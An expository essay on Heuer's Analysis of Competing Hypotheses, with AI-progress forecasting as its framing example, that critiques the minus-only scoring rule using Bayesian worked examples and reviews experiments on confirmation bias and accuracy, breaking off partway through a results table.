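# Analysis of Competing Hypotheses applied to forecasting AI futures

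## What the ratings mean and why only contrary evidence is counted

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure for judging rival explanations or forecasts by rating each item of evidence against all of them. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, devised it to help intelligence analysts resist confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, or give more weight to, evidence for what one already believes. Intelligence agencies teach it as one of their structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures for making reasoning explicit.

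The procedure has eight steps. The analyst lists the possible hypotheses, lists the evidence and arguments for and against each, and sets both out in a matrix to see which items help separate the hypotheses. The analyst then rewords the hypotheses where necessary and deletes evidence that doesn't separate them, ranks the hypotheses tentatively by trying to disprove them, and checks how far the ranking depends on a few critical items. The last two steps are to report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite, and to name future observations that would change the ranking.

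Forecasters can use the same procedure on the future of AI. Three rival hypotheses are that AI doing AI research will make progress accelerate even if computing power grows no faster than before (takeoff), that gains will slow markedly even though computing power keeps growing (plateau), and that the pace will rise or fall with the computing power available for training and experiments (compute-bound progress).

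An ACH matrix is a table with hypotheses as the columns and items of evidence as the rows. In each cell, the analyst rates how consistent that item is with that hypothesis. In the usual scored version, ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and the analyst adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis whose total is closest to zero ranks first.

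The word "consistent" has several meanings, and an analyst can put opposite marks in the same cell depending on which one they use. Ignoring every positive mark is also an odd way to treat evidence, so it needs a strong argument.

### What "consistent" can mean

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, complain that ACH never defines "consistency". An analyst might take it to mean how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, or how probable the hypothesis is in light of the evidence. It could also mean that one makes the other plausible or necessary, or just that the two seem alike. These are different ideas, as a single row of the matrix is enough to show.

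Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a hostile army near a border will attack this month. (All the figures are invented.) Attacks are rare, so the starting probability is 5%. The evidence is that the army's radios have gone quiet. An army about to attack keeps radio silence 90% of the time. An army with no such plan also goes quiet 45% of the time, because of holidays, maintenance or a change of codes.

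| What the analyst asks | Mark under "attack" | Mark under "no attack" |
|---|---|---|
| If the hypothesis is true, how probable is silence? | 90%, so +2 | 45%, so 0 |
| Given silence, how probable is the hypothesis? | 9.5%, so −2 | 90.5%, so +2 |
| Does silence look like the hypothesis? | Not much, so −1 | Very much, so +2 |
| Could silence and the hypothesis both be true? | Yes, so +1 | Yes, so +1 |

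The 9.5% comes from counting cases. Out of 2,000 such months, 100 end in an attack, and the radios are quiet in 90 of those. The other 1,900 end peacefully, and the radios are quiet in 855 of them. So an attack follows in 90 of the 945 quiet months.

Radio silence is twice as probable before an attack as otherwise, so it doubles the odds of an attack from 1:19 to 2:19. An attack is still improbable, so an analyst who asks how probable an attack is, given silence, writes −2 against "attack" even though the evidence has made it more probable. That −2 mostly reflects how rare attacks are, and the same rarity affects the ratings in every row of the matrix. Ten independent items as strong as the radio silence would multiply the odds by 1,024, making an attack about 54 times as probable as no attack. An analyst who rated all ten this way would give "attack" ten ratings of −2 and rank it last.

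In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) note that psychologists call mixing up the two probabilities the inverse fallacy. They also note that judging evidence by whether it looks like a hypothesis amounts to the representativeness heuristic, which psychologists have tied to several cognitive biases. That is a problem for a technique meant to remove bias. For example, a quiet border looks like peace, so an attacker would want one. The strict logical reading would leave almost nothing to add up, because hardly anything an analyst sees in advance flatly contradicts a forecast, and so hardly any cell would get a minus.

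A row should measure only the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, P(E|H). Statisticians call this the likelihood of the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describe that convention as confusing, and it is, because P(E|H) measures how likely the hypothesis makes the evidence.

The right question, how probable an item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, appeared early in the literature. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Its chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, suggests this question for analysts who want numbers in the cells, but only as a refinement for some cases. The standard instruction is to mark each item as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant, in whatever notation the analyst likes. Later official guidance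 differs on which approach to use. Mandel and colleagues quote a British defence ministry handbook that tells analysts to ask the likelihood question about every hypothesis, and an American government primer that mentions only evidence consistent with one hypothesis or with several. Two analysts with the same training could easily answer different questions when filling in the same matrix, and so could one analyst on two different days.

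### Diagnosticity

Reading the ratings as likelihoods makes diagnosticity, the central idea of ACH, precise. Heuer's chapter explains the idea with a thermometer. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to identify the illness because so many illnesses cause fever.

Put some rough numbers on it. Say that 90% of people with influenza have a fever, 90% of people with malaria, and 1% of healthy people. To compare two hypotheses, divide one likelihood by the other:

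likelihood ratio = P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)

For influenza against good health, the ratio is .90/.01, or 90. For influenza against malaria, it is .90/.90, or 1, so the thermometer doesn't help distinguish them. This reasoning follows the Law of Likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking put forward in 1965. According to the law as stated in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019), data are better evidence for one hypothesis than for another if they are more probable under the first. An item has no diagnosticity for a pair of hypotheses when the ratio is 1, and it has more the further the ratio moves from 1 in either direction, so ratios of 3 and 1/3 are equally diagnostic but favor opposite hypotheses.

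An item's diagnosticity therefore depends on which hypotheses are in the columns. In the thermometer example, the fever row may be the most useful one in the matrix when "healthy" is among the hypotheses, but it becomes useless if "healthy" is removed. So when analysts reword their hypotheses halfway through, as Heuer tells them to, they also have to re-examine the evidence they threw out.

The definition also shows that only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, not their size, so the five-point marks can mislead. Suppose an item has likelihoods of .02 and .001 under two hypotheses. Both are tiny, so both cells get −2, and an analyst following the usual advice would delete the row because it doesn't seem to separate the hypotheses. But the item is 20 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. An item with likelihoods of .95 and .60 might get +2 and +1, which looks like a bigger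 difference, but its ratio is only about 1.6.

Absent evidence works the same way. In 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and then India tested one. Heuer treats this as a failure to ask whether signs of a test would be visible if India was trying to hide it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a well-concealed plan leaves nothing visible 80% of the time, and that having no plan leaves nothing visible 95% of the time. Then "no sign of a test" has a likelihood ratio of about 0.84 for a concealed plan over no plan, which barely changes the odds. Heuer warns analysts against treating a hypothesis as disproved when it only lacks supporting evidence.

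### The argument for counting only the minuses

None of this is a reason to prefer negative marks. Heuer's chapter argues for that separately, roughly as follows. Evidence that fits a hypothesis usually fits some of its rivals too, so no amount of it can prove the hypothesis true, but a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject it. Analysts should therefore rank hypotheses by the evidence against them. The one with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely, and the pluses matter far less. The argument rests on the claim that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe and give it too much weight, so a good method should push them the other way.

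Heuer called the resulting order a rough ranking, but the scored version calculates it by adding up each hypothesis's negative ratings. Mandel and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 and a rival rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The rival wins, −1 to −2, although almost none of the evidence supports it.

Supporting evidence often fits several hypotheses, but that is not a good reason to count only contrary evidence. Contrary evidence can have the same defect, since a surprising event may count against every hypothesis in the table. The analyst also deletes the rows with no diagnostic value before ranking the hypotheses, so any plus that remains is in a row that separates at least some of them.

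A deeper problem is that evidence for one hypothesis is hard to distinguish from evidence against its rivals. If an item has a likelihood of .9 under A and .3 under B, the same three-to-one ratio counts for A and against B. The scored count misses this because each cell is rated separately, and .3 may seem too high for a minus.

The claim that one contrary item can refute a hypothesis comes indirectly from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting conjectures because it can never prove them. Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH misapplies Popper here. The asymmetry between proof and refutation holds for universal claims. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Intelligence questions are mostly about particular situations, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and few single observations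 could settle that either way. Forecasts about AI are similar. One startling new model would count against the claim that AI progress will slow markedly before 2030, but it wouldn't refute it. And when a forecast about a particular event comes due, the asymmetry disappears, because the forecast "the army will attack in June" is proved if the army attacks that month and refuted if it doesn't.

In terms of likelihoods, refutation means P(E|H) = 0. If the evidence is impossible under a hypothesis, observing it rules the hypothesis out, however much other evidence favoured it. Heuer's premise holds in that case, but not when the evidence is merely improbable. Any particular hand of thirteen cards is very improbable from a fair deck, yet nobody concludes from being dealt one that the deck is rigged. Evidence with a likelihood of .01 under a hypothesis even supports it if the likelihood under the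 rival is .005.

Likelihoods of exactly zero are also rarer than they look. Lakens, writing on how scientists frame research questions, points out that nobody tests a theory in isolation. Every test also relies on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions, and a bad result may be due to a fault in one of those. An analyst's instruments are mostly other people's reports. Suppose a hypothesis rules out a certain shipment, and a report arrives that the shipment took place. If such reports appear 5% of the time when there was no shipment, the likelihood of the report under the hypothesis is .05, not zero. Suppose also that under the rival hypothesis the shipment has a 50% chance of happening, and that a real one gets reported 90% of the time. The likelihood under the rival is then .475, and the ratio is 9.5 to 1 against the hypothesis that ruled the shipment out. That is strong evidence,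 but if that hypothesis began as a 20 to 1 favourite, it is still ahead by about 2 to 1.

The philosopher van Gelder (2009) promotes a different method, hypothesis mapping, in which the analyst draws boxes and arrows linking a question to hypotheses, evidence and arguments. Van Gelder holds that doing this with full rigour takes a proper grasp of co-premises, the further claims that an item needs before it bears on a conclusion. "The shipment took place" counts against the hypothesis only together with "the report is genuine" and "there is no innocent use for the cargo". A matrix cell has room only for a mark, so it can't show these co-premises. Still, van Gelder thinks maps and matrices have complementary strengths, and that an expert would pick whichever suits the problem.

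The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. If a single contrary item can refute a hypothesis, there is no reason to count how many there are. If contrary items only make a hypothesis less probable, it makes sense to add them up, but supporting items make it more probable and should be counted too.

### A case where the count picks the wrong hypothesis

To see how much harm this can do, suppose an analyst rates four items of evidence against two hypotheses, A and B, and marks an item as inconsistent with a hypothesis whenever its likelihood under that hypothesis is 0.2 or less.

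| Item | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Ratio, A to B | Minuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .9 | .3 | 3 | none |
| 2 | .9 | .3 | 3 | none |
| 3 | .9 | .3 | 3 | none |
| 4 | .2 | .5 | 0.4 | one, for A |
| All four | .1458 | .0135 | 10.8 | A has 1, B has 0 |

B has no evidence against it, so the count ranks it above A. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, favours A instead. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each item. If A and B started out equally probable, the odds are now 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.4, or 10.8 to 1 in favour of A, which gives A a probability of about 92%.

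The multiplication is valid only if the items are independent of one another under each hypothesis. If items 1 to 3 are one piece of news from three newspapers, that news should count only once, and the odds on A shrink to 3 × 0.4, or 1.2 to 1. Bayes' theorem doesn't prevent double counting, but it does provide a correct way to handle linked items, which is to ask how probable the second report is given the first. Karvetski and Mandel point out that ACH offers no guidance on linked evidence or on how to divide evidence into items.

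That second gap can change the result. If we merge items 1 to 3 into a single row, "all three of these things happened", its likelihood is .729 under A and .027 under B, so B also gets a minus and the count is tied. If we instead split item 4 into two details, their likelihoods under A could be .4 and then .5, which multiply to the same .2. Neither is low enough to count as a minus, so A loses its only one. The Bayesian answer stays at 10.8 to 1 in both cases because the products don't change. Changing the cut-off can also change the result. With the original rows, raising it from .2 to .3 gives B three minuses and A one.

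Heuer's "least evidence against" rule works if the analyst records the base-10 logarithm of each likelihood instead of a mark. No probability is greater than 1, so no logarithm is greater than zero, and each item counts at least slightly against every hypothesis under which it wasn't certain. The logarithms add up to −0.84 for A and −1.87 for B. The difference of 1.03 corresponds to odds of about 10.8 to 1, the same as before. The marks give the wrong result in the example because B has three medium-sized minuses, and the cut-off rounds each of them down to zero.

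### Priors and the opposite bias

The 10.8 to 1 odds assume that A and B started out equally likely, but a matrix doesn't record starting odds either. Mandel and colleagues object that ACH doesn't require analysts to consider prior probabilities or base rates, meaning how often this sort of thing happens in general. If A began at 1 to 20, the four items raise its odds only to 10.8 to 20, so B is still more likely. The break-even point is a prior of about 8.5% for A. An analyst who started below that and used the count would get the right answer by luck, because the low prior that makes B more likely isn't in the matrix.

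Heuer's advice to list assumptions and general knowledge alongside the reports partly answers this objection, since a base rate could then have its own row. But the lowest mark available is −2, which could mean odds of 20 to 1 or 20,000 to 1 against a hypothesis.

People who follow the instruction to do the opposite of what comes naturally may overdo it. Giving confirming evidence no weight is also a bias, and it won't necessarily cancel out the bias of giving it too much. Heuer reports that analysts who use the method commonly end up less sure of what they thought they knew and more open to the alternatives. That helps someone who was overconfident, but makes things worse for someone who was already too hesitant.

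The count also favours vague hypotheses, so a forecaster can do better by predicting less. Suppose each item of evidence could have turned out in three ways. Hypothesis A is specific and gives one outcome a probability of .9 and each of the others .05. Hypothesis B is vague and gives each outcome one third. With the cut-off at .2, B can never receive a minus, while A receives one whenever the outcome it rates most likely doesn't occur. If that outcome occurs for nine of ten independent items, A has one minus and B has none, so B wins, even though the likelihoods favour A by more than 1,100 to 1.

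The number of minuses also depends on how hard someone looked for them. An analyst who dislikes a hypothesis can always find another fact that counts against it and add a row for it. People usually worry that confirmation bias leads to a selective search for support, but it is just as easy to search selectively for contrary evidence, and the scored matrix would make the result look like a finding.

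### What the rule gets right

Still, the rule guards against a common mistake. Suppose there are eleven items of evidence. Ten have a likelihood of .9 under both A and B, and one has a likelihood of .05 under A and .5 under B. An analyst who favours A and looks for support will find the ten items and stop there. Counting minuses puts B ahead, and Bayes' theorem gives the same result, with the evidence favouring B by 10 to 1. The count works well in this situation, which is the one Heuer had in mind, because nearly all the support is useless and the one item that discriminates is strong evidence against the favourite.

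The count and Bayes' theorem must agree on which hypothesis is most probable if the priors are equal, the items are independent, every likelihood in the matrix is either a high value, h, or a low value, l, and the analyst gives a minus to each low one. The odds of A over B are then h/l raised to the power of B's minuses less A's minuses. If h is .8 and l is .1, each minus fewer multiplies a hypothesis's odds by 8, so the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is always the most probable. It also has the most pluses, because every column has the same number of cells, so ignoring the pluses gains nothing in the one case where the arithmetic is exactly right. The further a real matrix is from having only two likelihood values, the less the count can be trusted, and the errors start with middling likelihoods like B's .3.

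There is good reason to think the mistake Heuer was fighting is widespread. Dhami et al. (2019) call confirmation bias a popular explanation for intelligence failures such as the misjudgement of Iraq's weapons. In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, Wason asked 29 young adults to work out a hidden rule about numbers, and only six reached it without first announcing a wrong one. HeLAID the puzzle out so that anyone who looked only for confirming examples would almost certainly go wrong. However, a rule about all possible number triples is a universal claim, so Popper's asymmetry does hold for this puzzle. Only experiments can show whether counting minuses stops real analysts from favouring confirming evidence.

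Analysts get part of the benefit without any scoring rule. Lakens cites the biophysicist John Platt, who wanted researchers to ask of any planned experiment what hypothesis it would disprove. Platt favored keeping several hypotheses because it stops people from growing too attached to one. An analyst who fills in a row of the matrix has to consider how the evidence bears on every hypothesis, and so does most of what Platt wanted before adding up any ratings.

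Heuer's own method was also more careful than the scoring that came later. He says in the chapter that some evidence matters more than other evidence and that a plus or a minus cannot capture degrees of inconsistency. He tells the analyst to go back and reweigh the important items, and writes, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." Mandel and colleagues' criticisms of the tally therefore apply fully to the scored version but only partly to Heuer's. They still apply in part because Heuer advises treating pluses as far less significant, which is wrong whenever a plus sits in a row with a high likelihood ratio. The same chapter contains a remedy, which is Heuer's option of writing a probability in each cell. An analyst who does this can multiply the rows together, as later versions of the matrix do, and no longer has any reason to leave out the supporting evidence.

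## Experiments on confirmation bias

Confirmation bias covers several habits, and experiments on whether ACH reduces it have not all measured the same one. Dhami et al. include basing a conclusion on supporting evidence while ignoring conflicting evidence, and staying too confident after the supporting evidence turns out to be bad. People may also search only for favourable evidence, or weigh new evidence according to what they already believe. An ACH matrix could reduce one of these habits without affecting another.

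### The USS Iowa experiment

In April 1989 a gun turret exploded on the battleship USS Iowa, and investigators never conclusively established why. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004; journal version Lehner et al., 2008) used the case to test whether ACH stops people from judging new evidence by their existing beliefs. They offered three possible explanations: a crewman rammed the powder bags too fast or too far into the gun, friction caused a spark of static electricity, or the gun captain planted an incendiary device.

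The participants were 24 employees of a large research company, who did the exercise by email in two hours or less. Half, chosen at random, first worked through a tutorial on ACH and a practice matrix. They then read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15, marking each item from −2 to +2 against all three explanations as they went. The other half read the same items without a matrix and filled one in only at the end. After each round, everyone divided 100 points among the explanations by how likely they thought each was. The tutorial stressed contrary evidence but gave no rule for adding up the marks, so the experiment tested something closer to Heuer's own method than to the later scoring.

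The researchers measured bias by correlating the points participants gave an explanation in one round with their marks for new items under that explanation in the next. Suppose Ann gives sabotage 60 points after the first round and Bob gives it 20, and both then read the same 15 new items. If they judge those items on their merits, their marks under "sabotage" shouldn't depend on their earlier points. If Ann's marks add up to +7 and Bob's to +3, and the other participants follow the same pattern, then points and marks are correlated. A correlation of 0 would mean no such pattern, and 1 would mean that the marks rise in a straight line with the points. The researchers calculated a correlation for each of the three explanations at each of the three steps between rounds, then combined the nine into one figure.

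The combined correlation was .359 without ACH and .282 with it. Both were clearly above zero, so people in both groups tended to give higher marks to explanations they already favoured. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

This kind of correlation doesn't measure bias alone, because participants' beliefs weren't assigned at random. Someone who knows a lot about static electricity might use that knowledge to give friction many points in round one and high marks in round two, without the points influencing the marks. But chance should have spread such people across both groups, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the size of either correlation.

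### Weighting rather than misreading

The experiment is more informative about the form the bias took. The researchers had rated every item beforehand and discarded any whose direction they disagreed about. They could therefore distinguish getting an item's direction wrong from getting it right but giving the item too much or too little weight.

In cells where the researchers thought the item counted for or against the explanation, only 14 of the participants' 984 marks had the opposite sign. But participants tended to give an item +2 if it supported an explanation they liked, and +1 or 0 if it gave similar support to one they didn't. With the 14 opposite marks removed, the correlation between belief and marks in those cells was still .386.

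Participants also made 3,336 marks in cells where the researchers thought the item had no bearing on the explanation. They saw a bearing in 247 of them. From the second round on, the ACH group did this 101 times and the other group 78 times. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006), a technical report for the US Navy, sums up the experiment as showing fewer distortions among ACH users, but the ACH group made more of these errors. Its errors were more evenly split between favouring and opposing an explanation, with 53 of the 101 in favour, compared with 61 of the other group's 78.

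That is a success for ACH in a sense, but it has little to do with confirmation bias. The lean towards plus marks was about as strong for explanations a person didn't prefer (61% of such errors) as for the one they did (69%), and the difference was not significant. People without a matrix seem to have been too ready to see support for any explanation.

Cheikes and colleagues partly repeated an experiment that Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner published in 1989. In the original experiment, pairs of US Army intelligence analysts predicted which of three routes an enemy would use to attack, and then received 45 further reports that supported the two most likely routes equally. Their confidence tended to rise whichever route they had picked. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary, but gave them less weight than supporting ones and sometimes took them for deliberate deception.

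An analyst filling in the matrix must decide whether each item of evidence counts for or against each hypothesis, but people in these experiments mostly got that right without help. Their bias affected how strongly they rated the evidence, which the five-point scale leaves to personal judgement. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate may readily agree that a disappointing new model counts against that view, but rate it −1 where a sceptic would rate it −2. Over ten such rows their totals would differ by ten, and a colleague checking the table for misread evidence would find none.

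### What 24 people can show

Half of the Iowa participants had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of 9.5 years. The experiment's best-known figures come from splitting the results by experience.

| Correlation between belief and later marks | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as an analyst | .193 (7 people) | .774 (5 people) |
| Experience as an analyst | .303 (5 people) | .176 (7 people) |

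ACH appears to have removed most of the bias among inexperienced participants. Among experienced participants, the correlation was slightly higher with ACH, but not significantly so. These results are not enough to conclude that ACH helps only inexperienced people.

The .774 combines nine correlations, each calculated from five people. When Cheikes and colleagues tested the gap between .774 and .193, they counted the five people as 45 observations and the seven as 63, because each person appeared in all nine correlations. On that basis the gap was 4.15 standard errors, and a gap above about 2 is conventionally considered significant.

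This calculation has two problems. First, in the standard test, a correlation based on n people carries about as much information as n − 3 observations, and the loss of three applies to each of the nine correlations separately. Five people therefore contribute 9 × 2 = 18 observations and seven contribute 9 × 4 = 36, which shrinks the gap to about 2.9 standard errors. That would still be significant, but it assumes that the nine correlations are independent, which is the second problem. The same few people supply all nine, and since each person's points must add up to 100, anyone who gives more to friction must give less to something else. If the nine correlations merely repeated one another, the gap would be just under one standard error. It would be significant only if the nine together carried more information than four independent correlations, and the published figures don't show how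 much they carry.

The result for experienced analysts is no firmer. With only five and seven people in the groups, the gap between .303 and .176 is compatible with ACH helping professionals a good deal or making them worse. The researchers also hadn't recruited anyone for their experience and call the presence of 12 analysts fortuitous. Looking for subgroup differences after the fact makes it more likely that one will appear by chance.

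The ACH group marked each item on reading it, while the other group marked all 60 after settling on a final opinion. If that opinion influenced their marks, the delay would explain some of the correlation without ACH, and the comparison would overstate the effect of the matrix. The researchers found no sign of this, but they could check only the experienced analysts, because among the rest any effect of ACH itself would have been mixed with the effect of the delay. The check therefore doesn't cover the five people behind the .774.

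The researchers also looked for anchoring, the tendency to stick with one's first belief. They arranged the evidence so that ramming and sabotage would look like the best explanations early on. Nothing in the first two rounds counted against any explanation, and by the end friction had the least evidence against it. Ramming still finished first in both groups. Friction led only after the third round in the group without a matrix, with 37.2 points to ramming's 35.3, and it lost that lead in the fourth. Between the first and last rounds, friction's average rose from 22.9 points to 31.6 in the ACH group and fell from 30.2 to 28.5 in the other, but the difference between these changes was not significant.

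It isn't clear that participants should have changed their beliefs more. By the researchers' ratings, the evidence for friction outweighed the evidence against it by 9 points, compared with 7.25 for ramming and 7.75 for sabotage. Friction's lead was modest, so the ACH group's final averages of 36, 32 and 32 may be a fair reading of the mixed evidence. Participants also disagreed with some of the researchers' ratings, and nobody can say who was right because the true cause is unknown.

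### The version taught in Britain

A fairer trial would test ACH on a real intelligence problem, using the method as an intelligence service teaches it. Martha Whitesmith ran one in 2016, according to a chapter summary in ScienceGate's *serial position effects*. It used the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office then taught to British intelligence staff, and the problem was a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons that the United States used to support its 2003 invasion.

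Whitesmith looked for confirmation bias and serial position effects, in which the order of the evidence changes people's conclusions because they give too much weight to earlier or later items. ACH had no significant effect on how many participants showed either problem.

The British version asks people to rate how credible an item is and how well it separates the hypotheses, but only the second rating enters the score, and participants had no guidance on how to judge credibility. The possibility that somebody was lying influenced their credibility judgements most. The score therefore left out credibility, which was decisive in this case because much of the real intelligence on Iraq's biological weapons came from one source who had made it up.

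The experiment was again small. It had a 78% chance of detecting a large effect, conventionally a gap of 0.8 standard deviations between the groups, but only a 45% chance of detecting a gap of 0.5 and a 23% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3. Two groups of roughly 20 people would give similar chances. The result is decent evidence against a dramatic benefit from ACH, but the experiment would probably have missed a modest one.

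Order effects also complicate the Iowa result. If people give the most weight to what they read first, their early points and later marks may correlate even if they aren't trying to protect a favourite hypothesis. Whitesmith's comparison of earlier experiments, as ScienceGate summarises it, suggests that order effects vary with the volume of information, whether people rely on memory, and whether they have to account for their conclusions. A written matrix removes the need to rely on memory, but it adds accountability only if somebody else reads it.

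### Choosing which evidence to look for

The Iowa participants could not choose what they read, although analysts usually can. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020) studied the search for evidence in a much larger group. They gave 191 law students a criminal case with one main suspect and let each student ask six questions from a list of 24. Half the questions on the list could reveal incriminating information and half exonerating information. Some students had learned about ACH beforehand, and the rest had read general information about biases.

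Both groups preferred exonerating questions, whereas students who wanted to confirm the suspect's guilt would be expected to pick mostly incriminating ones. Both groups also rated the exonerating evidence as more important to their decision. After reading the answers, both thought the suspect less likely to be guilty than before, and ACH made no difference to their estimates of guilt.

The researchers expected a bias but found none, so ACH had nothing to correct. This may be partly because law students learn to presume innocence. The comparison group had also just read about biases, so the experiment compared ACH with a warning, which may itself be enough to make students more careful.

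Maegherman and colleagues also concluded that the students had not applied ACH properly. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix, and its average helpfulness rating was 57 out of 100. Such low use dilutes any effect the matrix has. For example, if the matrix shifts its users' choices by 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, but only a third of the group uses it, the difference between the groups will be about 0.2 standard deviations. With about 95 people in each group, an experiment would detect a difference that small only about 28% of the time. Looking at the matrix users alone wouldn't solve the problem, because they were probably more careful to begin with.

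### Reading a finished table

A more recent pair of experiments tested only how people draw a conclusion from a matrix that is already filled in. One of them had 161 participants, who were staff and students at a British university with an average age of 20. Each problem had two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, already labelled as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. In the key problem, participants would choose hypothesis A if they counted only the supporting evidence, but B if they counted only the contrary evidence or weighed both.

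Some participants saw the usual ACH table, with hypotheses as columns. Others saw the same table with hypotheses as rows, and the rest read a paragraph about each hypothesis. Overall, 56.5% chose A. Most people who saw the usual table or read the paragraphs chose A, while most of those who saw hypotheses as rows chose B. The format had a statistically significant but modest effect on this choice (.24 on a measure similar to a correlation). It had no effect on whether people changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, which about three quarters did in every group.

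One explanation is that people read across more easily than down. With hypotheses as rows, everything about a hypothesis lies on one line, and the minuses are hard to skip. Heuer worked the other way, comparing one item of evidence at a time with every hypothesis, so that an analyst would notice when an item fits them all. But the participants were reading marks that someone else had supplied, so the experiment is evidence about how to read a matrix and hardly any evidence about how to fill one in. An analyst could fill in the matrix item by item, then swap its rows and columns before drawing a conclusion. The swap takes almost no effort, though the evidence for it comes from one problem given to young people who weren't analysts.

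Choosing A is also not confirmation bias in the sense of the Iowa experiment, because the participants had no preferred answer when they opened the booklet. They were using a poor way of counting, and rearranging the table led more of them to use a better one.

The companion experiment tested 62 Dutch military intelligence analysts and officer cadets on the first day of a training course. All of them saw the standard ACH table. Their answers to two problems showed that 66% balanced the evidence for and against, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence. Most of them therefore already used both kinds of evidence, which Bayes' theorem would recommend over Heuer's rule.

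The 15% who counted only contrary evidence were in effect following the ACH rule. They did worst when the experimenters changed how credible the items of evidence were. Of the people who balanced the evidence, 98% correctly switched to the other hypothesis, compared with a third of those who counted only contrary evidence. That group had only nine people, so the figure is uncertain, but it fits the method, because a person who ignores supporting evidence has no reason to react when that evidence loses credibility.

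### Why the effects are so weak

These experiments provide little evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias. One explanation is that there was little bias to reduce. That fits the law students, who tended toward the opposite bias, and most of the Dutch analysts. It doesn't fit the Iowa participants, whose ratings followed their beliefs in both groups. Deciding between two hypotheses from a table of 12 labelled items is also much easier than working on a question that one has argued about for years. The Dutch result shows that analysts can balance evidence when someone else has rated it, and the Iowa result suggests that bias enters when people rate the evidence themselves.

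Another possibility is that people didn't follow the steps. This is plausible for the law students, and professionals behave similarly. Dhami et al. studied 50 analysts, half of them trained in ACH, and found that most of the trained analysts departed from its distinctive rule of judging hypotheses only by the evidence against them. Of the untrained analysts, 80% arranged the evidence in an ACH-style matrix of their own accord. This blurs the difference between the groups, so a trial can hardly show what ACH adds. If most trained staff abandon a step, that is a fault in the method as well as in the trial, because an agency gets only what its staff do after the course. This holds even if, as a defender of ACH could say, the method has never had a proper test.

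The remaining explanation is that ACH doesn't work even when people use it. The Iowa experiment comes closest to testing this, because its participants showed a bias and the ACH group rated every item against every hypothesis. The overall correlation was lower with ACH, at .282 against .359. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would require about 240 people in each group, even if all nine correlations were independent, and Cheikes and colleagues had 12. Their result is consistent with either a small benefit or none, but makes it unlikely that a matrix removes most of the bias in people generally.

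Who fills in the matrix may matter as much as how the matrix is designed. Pirolli describes a test of software that let several people work on a shared ACH matrix. Groups whose members started with different leanings showed less confirmation bias than groups whose members all leaned the same way. But the mixed groups did no better than people working alone, perhaps because the effort of collaborating offset the advantage. This is a reason not to let people who already agree about takeoff fill in a matrix on AI progress together. Having people rate the evidence separately would also expose the kind of bias the Iowa participants showed, since a −1 beside someone else's −2 is easy to see and argue about.

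## Experiments on the accuracy of probability judgements

A method can improve people's answers without reducing confirmation bias, and one that reduces the bias might still make their answers worse. Testing accuracy directly requires a problem with a known right answer, which real intelligence questions rarely have. Mandel and colleagues therefore invented a problem that Bayes' theorem can solve and gave it to 50 British intelligence analysts. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) uses the same analysts' written work to examine how they reached their answers.

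### Four tribes and twelve clues

In the story, a government has captured a man at random from a fictional region and wants to know which of four tribes he belongs to. He has taken a truth serum, so everything he says about himself is accurate. The briefing states how common each tribe is and how common 12 characteristics are within each. For example, 90% of the Conda and Dengo are under 40, compared with 10% of the Acanda and Bango. The man is under 40, has a job, doesn't practise a religion, and so on.

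To find the right answer, multiply each tribe's share of the population by the likelihoods of the 12 facts, then scale the four results so that they add up to 1. (This treats the facts as independent of one another within each tribe.) The figures in the briefing lead to these results:

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population (base rate) | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
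| Right answer | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |
| Answer without the base rates | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
| ACH score | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

Someone who weighs the 12 facts perfectly but forgets the base rates will choose Acanda, even though it is the least likely tribe. The man resembles an Acanda slightly more than a Conda, but there are six Conda for every Acanda.

All four tribes get the same ACH score when the matrix is filled in a natural way, with −2 where a fact has a likelihood of 10%, −1 where it has 25%, and no minus at 40% or above. An analyst might then delete the rows for having a job and not being well off, because both facts count against every tribe. The scores become −5, −5, −3 and −3, so two tribes still tie for first place. The deletion also discards useful evidence, since those two facts together favour Acanda or Bango over the other two tribes by 6.25 to 1.

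Half of the analysts, chosen at random, took their organisation's half-day ACH course and then had to work through all eight steps. The others took the course afterwards and could tackle the problem however they liked. The analysts had an average of 14 months' experience.

### What the analysts answered

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per probability | .26 | .21 |
| Sum of the four tribes' probabilities | 1.77 | 1.54 |
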